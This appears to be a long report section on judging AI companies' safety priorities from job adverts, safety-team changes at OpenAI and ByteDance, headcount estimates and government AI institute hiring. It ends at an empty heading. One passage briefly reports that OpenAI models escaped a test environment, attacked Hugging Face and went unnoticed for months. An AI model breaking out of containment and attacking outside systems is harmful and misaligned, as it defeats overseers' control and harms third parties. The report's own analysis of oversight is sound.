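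Much of the growth in sales jobs came from technical staff who help customers use AI. Their share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Hiring them is reasonable when a company's revenue is rising fast, and it doesn't show that either company cut its research. Anthropic's jobs outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of the total, but their number still rose if the total grew by more than about 20%.

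Denain and Hutcheson don't give a total for OpenAI, but they found 21 roles on its in-house chip design project, which they say made up 3% of its listed roles. This implies that OpenAI had around 700 open roles, of which about 50 were in research and 200 in sales. The total could be anywhere from 600 to 840, because 3% could be rounded from anything between 2.5% and 3.5%.

The research shares, 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, don't measure safety work, because research includes making models more capable and many safety jobs, such as the cyber analyst's, are not research. The share of safety jobs could be higher or lower at either company. Finding out would mean going through the same adverts again with safety as a category.

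Comparisons between companies are also difficult because the total number of adverts depends on which work each company does in-house. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs and its research share will look larger than if it sold them itself. xAI had 27 open roles for people who label or produce training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no such dedicated roles, and Denain and Hutcheson think other companies tend to outsource this work. If xAI outsourced it too, its safety share would rise even if it advertised no more safety jobs. It is safer to compare a company with itself a year earlier, or to leave sales and data labelling out of every company's total.

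Adverts seem most informative when a company starts something new. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device, and one of them, for a camera engineer, showed that it was planning a portable product with a camera. For existing products, Denain and Hutcheson often couldn't tell whether a role would expand a feature or build a new one. In safety, too, a company's first advert for someone to study AI persuasion is probably better evidence of a change in its priorities than its fortieth advert for a security engineer, though both add one to the count.

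### What a curated board leaves out

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling what it considers the world's most pressing problems, including catastrophic risks from AI. Its job board listed 3,654 adverts in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Each advert has tags for the main skills it requires. Many have two or three, so the percentages of adverts with each tag add up to more than 100.

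| Skill | All 3,654 adverts | 645 adverts from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% |
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% |

The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Among the other 3,009 adverts, only about 12% required information security. Part of the difference arises because frontier companies need more people to protect their models from theft, while think tanks usually have no models worth stealing.

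The board's rules explain another part. 80,000 Hours aims not to list frontier-company jobs that would make AI more capable. That excludes many research and engineering jobs but few security jobs, which raises security's share. In 2024 it also restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The OpenAI restriction can't account for the whole pattern, because security's share was 45.5% for Anthropic alone. The 48.7% figure covers only jobs that 80,000 Hours thought worth listing, and the companies' own recruiting could look quite different.

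This is also why research can be 37% of company adverts on the board and only 12% or 7% in Denain and Hutcheson's data. They calculated research's share of all the jobs the companies advertised, while the board's total leaves out most sales jobs. The definitions also differ, since a security job that requires some research experience can have a research tag on the board.

80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, an increase of 67%, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. Most of the growth came during 2023, and the number then levelled off until a record month in January 2025. The 3,654 adverts may not follow the same definition, but if they do, these averages leave about 1,800 for January 2025 to early March 2026, or roughly 125 a month. That would be slower growth than in 2024.

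Some of the increase came from better data collection, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had improved at adding jobs over the years. It also found that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Governments and nonprofits may have wanted more policy staff that year, when AI was constantly in the news. But an organisation that has just decided policy work is important will probably look harder for policy jobs, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

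An apparent trend at OpenAI has the same weakness. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported seeing fewer safety-relevant adverts from OpenAI over the previous year and more from Google DeepMind. During that period, 80,000 Hours also tightened its rule for OpenAI. The decline could be real, but checking would require applying the same rule to OpenAI's adverts from before and after the change.

Reviewers for the 80,000 Hours job board normally spend less than a minute on a role if they know the employer and the type of job. 80,000 Hours warns that it may miss good roles outside the United States and Britain, and at large employers with too many adverts to check. If a company grows from 200 open roles to 700, reviewers may overlook more of its safety jobs, and the board would then show slower growth in safety roles than the company's own site. 80,000 Hours also states that the number of roles in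 a problem area is "not a sign" of how important it considers that area.

A recent version of the board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours noted that these included only safety, policy and security roles. These counts don't show what share of a company's recruiting is for safety. Dividing OpenAI's 28 by its roughly 700 open roles in March 2026 gives 4%, but this combines a selected list with an unselected total from a different date. It also counts policy and security jobs as safety and omits any safety jobs the reviewers missed.

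Taking adverts directly from employers' systems avoids the curator's judgement. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did this on 17 June 2026 and found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours had found that most AI-related jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years of experience. The two results may be compatible, because a job with "senior" in its title may require only six years. However, the direct method covers only organisations with a machine-readable public feed. The sample is also small. Since 6% of 69 roles is about four jobs, a single new internship programme could change that share noticeably.

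### How well adverts predict hiring

Labour economists have long compared job adverts with employment records, and the results for whole economies are encouraging. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed data with public employment statistics* (2024) found that the site's adverts moved closely with official vacancy figures in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and the United States. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes economist Marissa Hashizume's comparison of 11.5 million expired American adverts with an estimated 183.8 million job changes in 2025. For most of the 22 occupational groups, the group's share of adverts was within two percentage points of its share of job changes.

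Computing, one of the exceptions, made up 7% of expired adverts but only 4% of job changes, probably because employers advertise one remote job in many places. Anthropic lists its cyber analyst job under San Francisco, New York, Washington and remote work. A website that lists jobs by location could show it as four adverts, and someone who combined several job boards could count it again on each of them.

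There is also evidence for individual companies. *Vacancies, employment outcomes and firm growth* links online adverts in Denmark to records of who worked where. After a firm posted a vacancy, its hiring rate tended to be 4.4 percentage points higher, and most of the additional hires (85%) came within two months. The increase was larger at small, low-wage and fast-growing firms. Frontier companies grow fast but pay very high wages, so their increase could be larger or smaller than average. In the United States, LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data* quotes an academic study in which changes in a company's adverts predicted its later headcount. LinkUp sells the data used in that study, so it has an interest in the result, though the study was peer-reviewed.

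These findings support treating a rise in a company's adverts as evidence that it will hire more people, but they don't give a fixed number of hires per advert. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) uses a monthly survey of about 16,000 American workplaces to calculate the "vacancy yield", the number of hires in a month divided by the number of vacancies at the end of the month before. The average from 2001 to 2006 was 1.3. It was 3.1 in construction but 0.8 in both government and the information industry, and it fell from 1.6 in workplaces with fewer than ten employees to 0.7 in those with more than 1,000. The yield can exceed 1 because the month-end count excludes jobs that employers advertise and fill within the same month, so it isn't the proportion of vacancies filled.

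Counting the adverts open on one day can also make companies that recruit slowly look keener to hire than those that recruit quickly. Davis and colleagues estimated that workplaces with stable employment filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies each day, while those growing by at least 7% in a month filled more than 10%. If a company advertises and fills six safety jobs a month, but fills only 2% of its open jobs each day, each job stays open for about 50 days and an outsider will usually see about ten adverts. If another company hires the same number but fills 10% a day, each job stays open for about ten days and the outsider will usually see about two. Counting adverts when they first appear would give six a month for both companies.

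Some adverts don't correspond to a vacancy. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*, the company says it has filled its places for 2025 but is leaving the form open because it expects the team to grow. The advert is useful evidence of what Anthropic would like to do later, but not of a current vacancy. The survey that Davis and colleagues used counts a vacancy only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively looking for someone from outside. The honesty advert would not have counted while there was no place to fill. Other data sets follow other rules, and the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* concludes that no single definition of a job opening is the correct one.

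Some adverts are for "ghost jobs", which employers don't intend to fill soon, or at all. Greenhouse, a recruitment platform that Anthropic uses, found that around 20% of the adverts on its system were ghost jobs, according to Entrepreneur's *‘More Soul-Crushing Than Ever’*. Construction, the arts, food and law had the most, so the rate at AI companies may be lower. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) points out that an extra advert costs an employer almost nothing, and that outsiders can rarely prove an advert is empty because the employer can always blame a shortage of good candidates. That excuse is believable for a job requiring expertise in both machine learning and virology. An expert quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, suspected a more innocent explanation, that many ghost jobs are just old adverts nobody has deleted.

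Ghost jobs distort the trend in adverts mainly when their share changes. If one advert in five is for a ghost job every year, 50% growth in adverts still means 50% growth in real vacancies. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The internet has changed the way employers recruit* (2025) found that American job openings had trended upwards while hires stayed fairly steady, and suggested that cheaper advertising had contributed. Employers who can advertise for almost nothing may wait longer for a perfect candidate, so over five or ten years a count of safety adverts could rise faster than the number of people hired.

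Recruitment without adverts causes the opposite error. Davis and colleagues found that workplaces with no vacancy at the end of a month made 42% of all hires in the following month, partly because some of them advertised and filled jobs in between. An earlier version of *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* estimated that more than one in six hires were made without any vacancy. For AI safety, the missing hires are probably the most senior ones. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. A company that hires a famous researcher to lead its work on loss of control, without advertising the job, has made a bigger commitment than one that advertises for three analysts, but an index of adverts would miss that hire.

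A company can hire several people through one advert. Anthropic's habit of naming the harm in each job title therefore raises its advert count relative to a company that hires ten "safety analysts" through one page. A difference between the two counts would partly reflect how the companies write titles.

### Choosing between a count and a share

A hypothetical company advertises 200 jobs in the first year, including 30 in safety, and 450 in the second, including 45 in safety.

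| Figure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety adverts | 30 | 45 | How many safety jobs is the company trying to fill? |
| All adverts | 200 | 450 | How fast is the company trying to grow or replace staff? |
| Safety's share of adverts | 15% | 10% | How much of its recruiting is for safety? |
| Safety's share of the increase | – | 6% | Where did the extra recruiting go? |

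The number of safety adverts grew by half while their share of all adverts fell by a third. The number matters more for judging whether enough people will be available to test the next model for help with biological weapons, because 45 testers can do more than 30 regardless of how many salespeople the company hires. The share is better evidence of priorities, since it shows how the company spent its extra money. The share also matters if safety work has to grow with the business, for instance because twice as many customers produce twice as many flagged accounts.

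Neither figure shows whether safety is becoming a larger or smaller part of the company. Suppose the company started with 1,000 staff, of whom 100 worked on safety, and that every advert led to one hire and nobody left. After the first year it would have 130 safety staff out of 1,200, or 10.8%. After the second it would have 175 out of 1,650, or 10.6%. Safety's share of adverts would have fallen by a third, but its share of staff would have barely changed and would still be higher than at the start. Safety's share of staff rises or falls depending on whether its share of hires is above or below its current share of staff. A share of adverts is therefore hard to interpret without at least a rough headcount, which companies publish rarely and in vague terms.

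Removing standing calls and duplicates can change the result as much as a year of recruiting. Suppose that five of the 45 safety adverts in the second year were standing calls and four repeated the same job in another city. That leaves 36, so growth was 20% rather than 50%, if none of the first year's adverts needed removing. Safety's share of all 450 adverts would fall from 10% to 8% if the analyst cleaned only the safety adverts, but it would stay at 10% if applying the same rule to all 450 removed 90. People who study safety are tempted to check the safety adverts carefully and take the total from the top of the careers page.

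The definition of a safety job also has to be the same for every year counted. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) uses figures from the data company Lightcast, which counts a job as an AI job if the advert lists at least one AI-related skill. Lightcast revises its list of skills every year to keep up with the technology. That makes sense for a broad measure, but some of the year-to-year change may come from the revisions. An analyst counting safety jobs could apply a new definition to old adverts too, if somebody has kept their full text.

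Job titles alone are not enough to classify adverts. Work Shift's *Job postings aren't jobs* describes a test of four programs that assign occupations to job titles, using 65,645 titles from official filings. At the most detailed level, the programs were right between 30% and 49% of the time. Safety jobs may be even harder to classify, because a "research engineer" could be studying deception by models or making training faster. Two people who read every advert and classify it separately would do better, and their disagreements would show how uncertain the categories are. For a company with about 40 safety adverts, this would take each person an afternoon, although finding those 40 among several hundred open roles would take longer.

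A workable record would include a weekly copy of each company's public job feed, with each advert's requisition number, full text, first publication date and the date it disappeared. Researchers could use the requisition number to help avoid counting one job several times, and the text to mark standing calls and record the threat model and type of work. A disappearance could mean a hire, a cancelled post or a new title, so it shouldn't count as a hire without other evidence, such as a new employee's public profile. Collection has to begin before a risk becomes fashionable, because companies take old adverts down. Someone who starts after the first headlines about AI persuasion may never find out how many people companies were trying to hire to work on it the year before.

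## What does it show when a company forms, renames or closes a safety team?

When a company announces a safety team, outsiders may learn the team's mandate, leader, size and resources, and whom the leader reports to. The company chooses which of these details to publish, and it usually doesn't have to publish them again a year later.

| Part of the announcement | How an outsider could check it later | Main difficulty |
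|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Read the team's papers, safety reports and job adverts | A company can describe the same team in several ways |
| Leader | Look at public profiles and news reports | Companies sometimes change leaders without telling anyone |
| Size | Count people who name the team on their profiles | Some have no profile, and others divide their time |
| Resources | Ask current or former staff | Only insiders can see how much computing power a team uses |
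| Reporting line | Look for memos and spokespeople's statements | An organisation chart doesn't show whose advice executives follow |

Computing power is the hardest part of a safety team to check and probably the most informative. Chips that run safety experiments can't train a product at the same time, so in Spence's model a company that wanted only the reputation would have a strong reason to break a promise of computing power. A company gives up much less when it gives the team a new leader or mandate. Outsiders tend to have good evidence of those changes but poor evidence of how much computing power the team gets.

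### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI stopped looking for a successor to its head of trust and safety, who had left in July, and replaced his division with three teams. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of foundation models. The number of teams would have risen from one to three even if nobody new had joined.

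OpenAI promised computing power to Superalignment, a safety team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites a report in Fortune magazine that the team never got what OpenAI had promised. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's public complaint that safety had come second to "shiny products". An analyst who had recorded the promise as a commitment in 2023 would have had to correct the entry a year later, and could have done so only because insiders talked to journalists.

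Even when a company keeps a promise to give its safety team computing power, the team may get less than the promise suggests. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and promises the team a tenth of what it has today. If it owns 100,000 chips three years later, the team's 1,000 chips are 1% of the total. Whether the promise refers to current or future computing power matters as much as the percentage.

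*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that about 16 remained by August 2024. AGI refers to systems that could do a wide range of human work on their own. The figures rest on Kokotajlo's count alone, and he decided whose work qualified. If they are roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months, but someone tracking only team names would have recorded a single closure.

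In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, resigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* reports that the members would move to other departments. Part of the team went to the new chief economist, but Brundage didn't specify where the others would go, according to Fortune (2024). Where they went matters because someone who moves from AGI policy to economic research may still do useful work on AI's effects without working on any of the five threat models. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage later left OpenAI, telling colleagues that, after his departure and the team's closure, leaving was a better way to pursue the same goals. A report that staff were reassigned when their team closed is therefore weaker evidence of where they work a year later.

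OpenAI formed another team, Mission Alignment, a month before it closed AGI Readiness. Mission Alignment had six or seven members and lasted 17 months, until February 2026. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, writes that OpenAI set it up to explain the company's goals to the public and its own staff, and that it also aimed to keep AGI in line with human interests. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description of the team's task as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". By Çıtak's account, much of the team's work was communications. If the company's description is accurate, the work was close to research on loss of control, and closing the team was a much greater loss to safety research.

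A spokesperson said the members would do similar work in their new roles and called the change routine for a fast-growing company. Josh Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist, studying how the world would respond to AGI. He had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), so he held the new position for about six months at most.

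In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. According to WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them in shorter cycles. If a model is ready weeks after training rather than months, a separate safety team that sees it only at the end has little time to change anything. The same pressure also gives Glaese, who now manages both research and safety staff, more reason to overrule safety staff who ask for a delay.

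We can't tell whether these closures are a trend specific to safety without knowing how often other teams close. OpenAI also shut down its video app Sora in 2026, and twelve executives had left that year by August, so the company was reorganising much more than safety. If OpenAI closes a third of its small teams every year, the loss of one safety team is weak evidence about its safety priorities. Nobody outside the company seems to have counted the other closures, and journalists have less reason to report the closure of a payments team than of a team meant to prevent catastrophe.

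### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team had already lost two leaders and been reorganised once before the dispute of August 2026. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025, and outsiders found out weeks later from his LinkedIn page. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all governance. OpenAI nevertheless advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

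The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Scandinaro is staying to work on recursive self-improvement, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

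TNW points out that both sides agree senior staff in several teams now hold these responsibilities. They disagree about whether those staff still form a team. If a team is any group with a common manager, Preparedness still exists, although Jain presumably manages many other people too. If a team has to produce a joint assessment of a model, neither account shows whether Preparedness still does.

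OpenAI's advert *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* slightly supports the company's account. In mid-October 2026 it still described a Preparedness team that measured dangerous capabilities and maintained the company's framework for handling them. It also offered $380,000 to $500,000 a year for work on "loss of control risk". But the advert had been online since at least June, so the description may be out of date. An advert written after August would be better evidence.

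It is just as easy to make the opposite error and accept a disputed closure as fact. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents the closure as fact in a summary that an AI system wrote. A researcher who counted closures from that database would not learn that OpenAI disputes this one. It would be more accurate for the entry to say that the team's responsibilities moved and that its status is disputed.

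A more useful check is which threat models still have somebody in charge. OpenAI's original framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The spokesperson's list in 2026 includes nobody for persuasion or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The list was one sentence to a journalist and may be incomplete, and self-improvement overlaps with autonomy. Still, an outsider could ask the company who is in charge of each threat model and get a clear answer, which is unlikely if they ask whether a team "really" exists.

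### Closer to the decisions, or nobody in charge?

Supporters of such changes argue that safety staff have more influence when they sit with the people who build the product. A central team's warnings can be filed and ignored, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who build it. A cybersecurity specialist who works with those engineers could notice a weakness in a test environment before anyone runs a dangerous model in it. In Ocasio's terms, she gains a channel to the people who design the model.

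Critics answer that several people can each judge their own area sensibly while nobody judges the overall risk. Suppose three teams each estimate a 3% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe in their area, and the company accepts anything below 5%. All three approve the release. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, which is above the limit. Someone has to do that calculation and have the authority to stop the release. At OpenAI, that could be Jain or the Safety Advisory Group. But Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework did not name the group's members.

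Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two readings.

| Evidence | If safety staff gained influence | If nobody owns the whole judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to models | Safety staff alter designs early in training | They mostly document finished models |
| Safety reports | One conclusion that weighs the risks together | A separate verdict for each risk |
| Delayed releases | OpenAI can name who decided and why | Accounts differ about who decided |
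| Former members' work | Most still spend their time on the same risks a year later | Many have drifted into product work |

The evidence so far doesn't all favour the critics. Weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody noticed the breakout for months, and Preparedness had a named head for much of the year. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company considered a critical threshold. This sequence doesn't establish that the new structure works better, because the old team's thresholds and tests may have led to the August decision, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made it.

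The earlier dispersal, in 2025, is no more conclusive. Within weeks of Candela's departure, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times had just reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, though OpenAI did not consider that description "very fair". But OpenAI had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, probably while Candela still ran Preparedness. Reports were therefore probably late or missing both with and without a head of preparedness.

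TNW proposes watching whether OpenAI announces the next pause itself or someone else discovers it. This would be a good test of the company's openness but a weaker test of who is responsible for the decision, because a company could announce a pause that five managers had argued about for a month, or keep quiet about one that a single responsible executive ordered in an hour. Outsiders also see only the pauses that happen. A delay that safety staff requested and were refused would be more informative, but it would normally stay secret.

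### When the structure and the work come apart

Both readings assume that the organisation chart affects what people do. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that it often doesn't. Organisations create offices, titles and procedures partly because regulators, investors and the public expect them, and having them makes an organisation look legitimate whether or not they improve its work. Following the procedures strictly could interfere with that work, so the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from what its staff do each day, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". It sets vague goals, avoids close inspection and trusts professionals to handle the details. In one of their examples, a hospital can show that it treats patients without showing that it cures them.

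Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. An executive may sincerely want a safety team, approve one, and then give the computing power to whichever team has a product due next month. If the report about Superalignment's missing computing power is correct, that team was partly decoupled, because it had a name, famous leaders and a mandate but not all the means to carry it out. A former employee described a milder version to Obsolete, writing that even inside OpenAI it was hard to know which safety promises the company had made, whether it had kept them and whose job they were. If employees found this hard, outsiders have little chance of working it out from announcements.

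David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had overseen safety reports for 12 of its launches. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and that racing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's view deserves weight because he criticised a system he had helped to build, but colleagues who thought the procedures worked had less reason to speak publicly.

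Researchers who leave a safety team may have been dismissed, so a departure is not necessarily a protest. 爱范儿 also reports that three alignment and safety researchers left OpenAI that same week, and that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. It would be wrong to count these three among the safety staff who quit in October 2026. Achiam, who had already left, thought the company should explain what kind of information could justify the dismissals.

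Because of decoupling, what a closure shows depends on how much influence the team had. If it had little, that was already evidence of low priority, and closing the team removes little except the appearance. If it had real influence, the closure may matter a great deal. Work can also continue after the formal structure has gone, the reverse of what Meyer and Rowan described, and OpenAI says this happened when Mission Alignment's members moved to other teams. In every case, the best evidence is what the people did before and after the change, and their papers, contributions to safety reports and public profiles show at least part of it.

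### ByteDance's new team

In October 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced in unusual detail that its AI research unit, Seed, had created an Alignment & Preparedness team and wanted to recruit ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) calls this a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China with a separate safety and alignment department.

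ByteDance's advert describes a specific mandate, which is to train AI agents not to deceive users or take unauthorised actions, and to test models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This covers three of the five threat models. The post pays $254,400 to $588,000 a year, so ten people on this scale would cost $2.5 million to $5.9 million, not counting shares. Salaries in Beijing and Shanghai may differ.

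Seed also promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. This could mean comparable per researcher or in total. If a model team has 500 people and 50,000 chips, a safety team of ten would get 1,000 chips on the first reading and 50,000 on the second. The advert mentions only "substantial compute resources", which could mean either amount or much less. After Superalignment, there is good reason to record this as a promise until somebody inside confirms that the team received the chips.

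The team may be less new than it looks. ByteDance had earlier advertised for a Seed Responsible AI team that researched how to make foundation models and agents reliable, safe and trustworthy. It might have renamed that team, split it or kept it alongside the new one. The ten posts would be a large addition if the old team keeps all its staff, but could be a small one if some of them replace existing posts.

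Seed gave a partly commercial reason for the investment, telling potential recruits that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. As with a team that catches fraud, the commercial benefit makes the investment weaker evidence that Seed prioritises safety. It also makes the explanation more believable, and a team that helps the business may be harder to close in a bad year. Work on agents that exceed their authority is likely to continue because it has commercial value, while work on nuclear weapons risks probably depends more on executives' concern or on pressure from governments.

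ByteDance's safety team is too new for anything to have gone wrong, so its announcement is more comparable to OpenAI's launch of Superalignment in 2023 than to the reports of 2026. By October 2027 outsiders could check how many of the ten posts ByteDance filled, whether the team had published anything, and whether the independent testing that Seed said it would seek had taken place. AsiaOne names no leader for the team, so outsiders can't yet use its leadership as a check.

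Such disclosures are rare in China, so comparing announcements across countries would mostly measure companies' willingness to announce. A Chinese company with twenty safety researchers and no press release would score zero. Silence from an American frontier company is somewhat more informative, because its rivals publish the names of their safety teams and journalists follow changes to them closely.

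### Checking announcements against headcount

Headcounts show how many people work on safety, which announcements about safety teams leave out. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) concluded from what she calls a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports that about 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

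Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, compared with two or three at xAI. The Mission Alignment team had six or seven members, about 3% of OpenAI's total, so closing it could not have changed that total much even if all of them had stopped working on safety. ByteDance's ten posts would be about 5% of OpenAI's total. Changes of this size get headlines because the team has a name, while a company can add or lose thirty people across several teams without anyone outside noticing.

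The estimate is hard to use for anything more precise. Mentat notes that it leaves "safety" roles undefined, although alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. The choice of definition could easily double a company's total. If OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI had three, about 170 remained for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, but in July Anthropic told Axios that it alone employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. The two accounts could both be right if Anthropic had grown quickly since March, or if it counted people who handle misuse, for whom it had 32 openings, and Olson did not.

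For the same reason, we can't measure the growth of OpenAI's safety staff by comparing Kokotajlo's 2024 count of about 16 people with the later figure of about 200. He counted people who worked on AGI safety, and the 200 probably include many who protect users of existing products.

Shortly after Olson's column appeared, reports emerged that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total staff during 2026. If it did, it would have to hire almost 200 more safety staff to keep their share of the workforce constant.

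Published research can also be used to estimate safety's share of a company's work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this, but concedes in its opening note that its measurement is accurate while its connection to what it is meant to capture is doubtful. Papers can show that people still study the same danger after their team closes, which a headcount based on team names would miss. They reveal little about staff who investigate misuse or secure a model's test environment, because much of that work stays private.

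Headcount becomes a less reliable measure of safety work when a company moves safety staff into product teams, which is when outsiders most want such a measure. Suppose a company replaces a team of six people who work full time on deception by AI models with twelve engineers who each spend half their time on it. The total hours stay the same, but the number of full-time safety staff falls from six to zero. If the engineers later spend only a tenth of their time on deception, the hours fall by 80% and the headcount stays at zero. The company could settle much of the argument about whether its safety work has shrunk by publishing the hours its staff spend on each threat model before and after the change.

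## What do the hiring calls of government AI institutes reveal?

Companies can keep most facts about their safety staff private, but recruitment rules force governments to publish some of them. British Civil Service rules require officials to list every criterion they will use to select candidates. The AI Security Institute's early 2026 advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, therefore shows what the interviewers were looking for, including deep knowledge of either cybersecurity or AI alignment. American federal notices give the pay range, the closing date and the legal authority for the hire. The EU states the contract type, the article of its staff rules that permits it and the budgets that must cover it.

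These details often help an outsider tell whether a post is funded or only hoped for, which is hard to do with a company's advert. But government adverts can also be misleading, because officials have to fit new work into old job categories and describe it in whatever vocabulary their political leaders prefer, and they may start recruiting before anyone has approved the funding.

### Job categories that hide the job

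In December 2025 the US centre, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advertised for an AI research scientist to develop better ways of testing AI systems. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the official title as "IT Specialist (AI)". NIST places each of the centre's jobs in a numbered federal occupational series, and it used the IT series again for someone to evaluate biological AI models. It wanted candidates who understood biosecurity and, at the senior level, had highly cited publications, but they also needed IT-related experience that demonstrated customer service. NIST advertised for a social scientist to manage relations with frontier companies. Anyone who sorted these jobs by occupation would badly misjudge what the centre does, but could correct the mistake by spending a few minutes reading the duties.

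Some sentences in the adverts carry little information because they are standard legal wording. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) refers to a "severe shortage of candidates", as do the adverts for the biology and partnerships jobs. The phrase accompanies direct-hire authority, which lets the agency hire without rating and ranking all the applicants. It is good evidence that the centre had permission to hire quickly, but not that it had tried and failed to find a social scientist.

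Comparing base salaries in British adverts can also mislead. The lowest band in the early-2026 advert had a base salary of £35,720. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026, the base for the same band was £39,850, or 12% more. The total package was £65,000 to £75,000 in both adverts, because the institute had cut its technical allowance by £4,130, as much as it had raised the base. Staff would gain only through their pensions, to which the employer would add about £1,200 more a year.

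In early 2026, the allowance made up more than half of the £145,000 package in the top band. An exception this large to normal civil service pay probably needed approval from outside the institute, so the allowance is better evidence of the government's commitment than the job titles are.

### The EU's estimate of 40 posts

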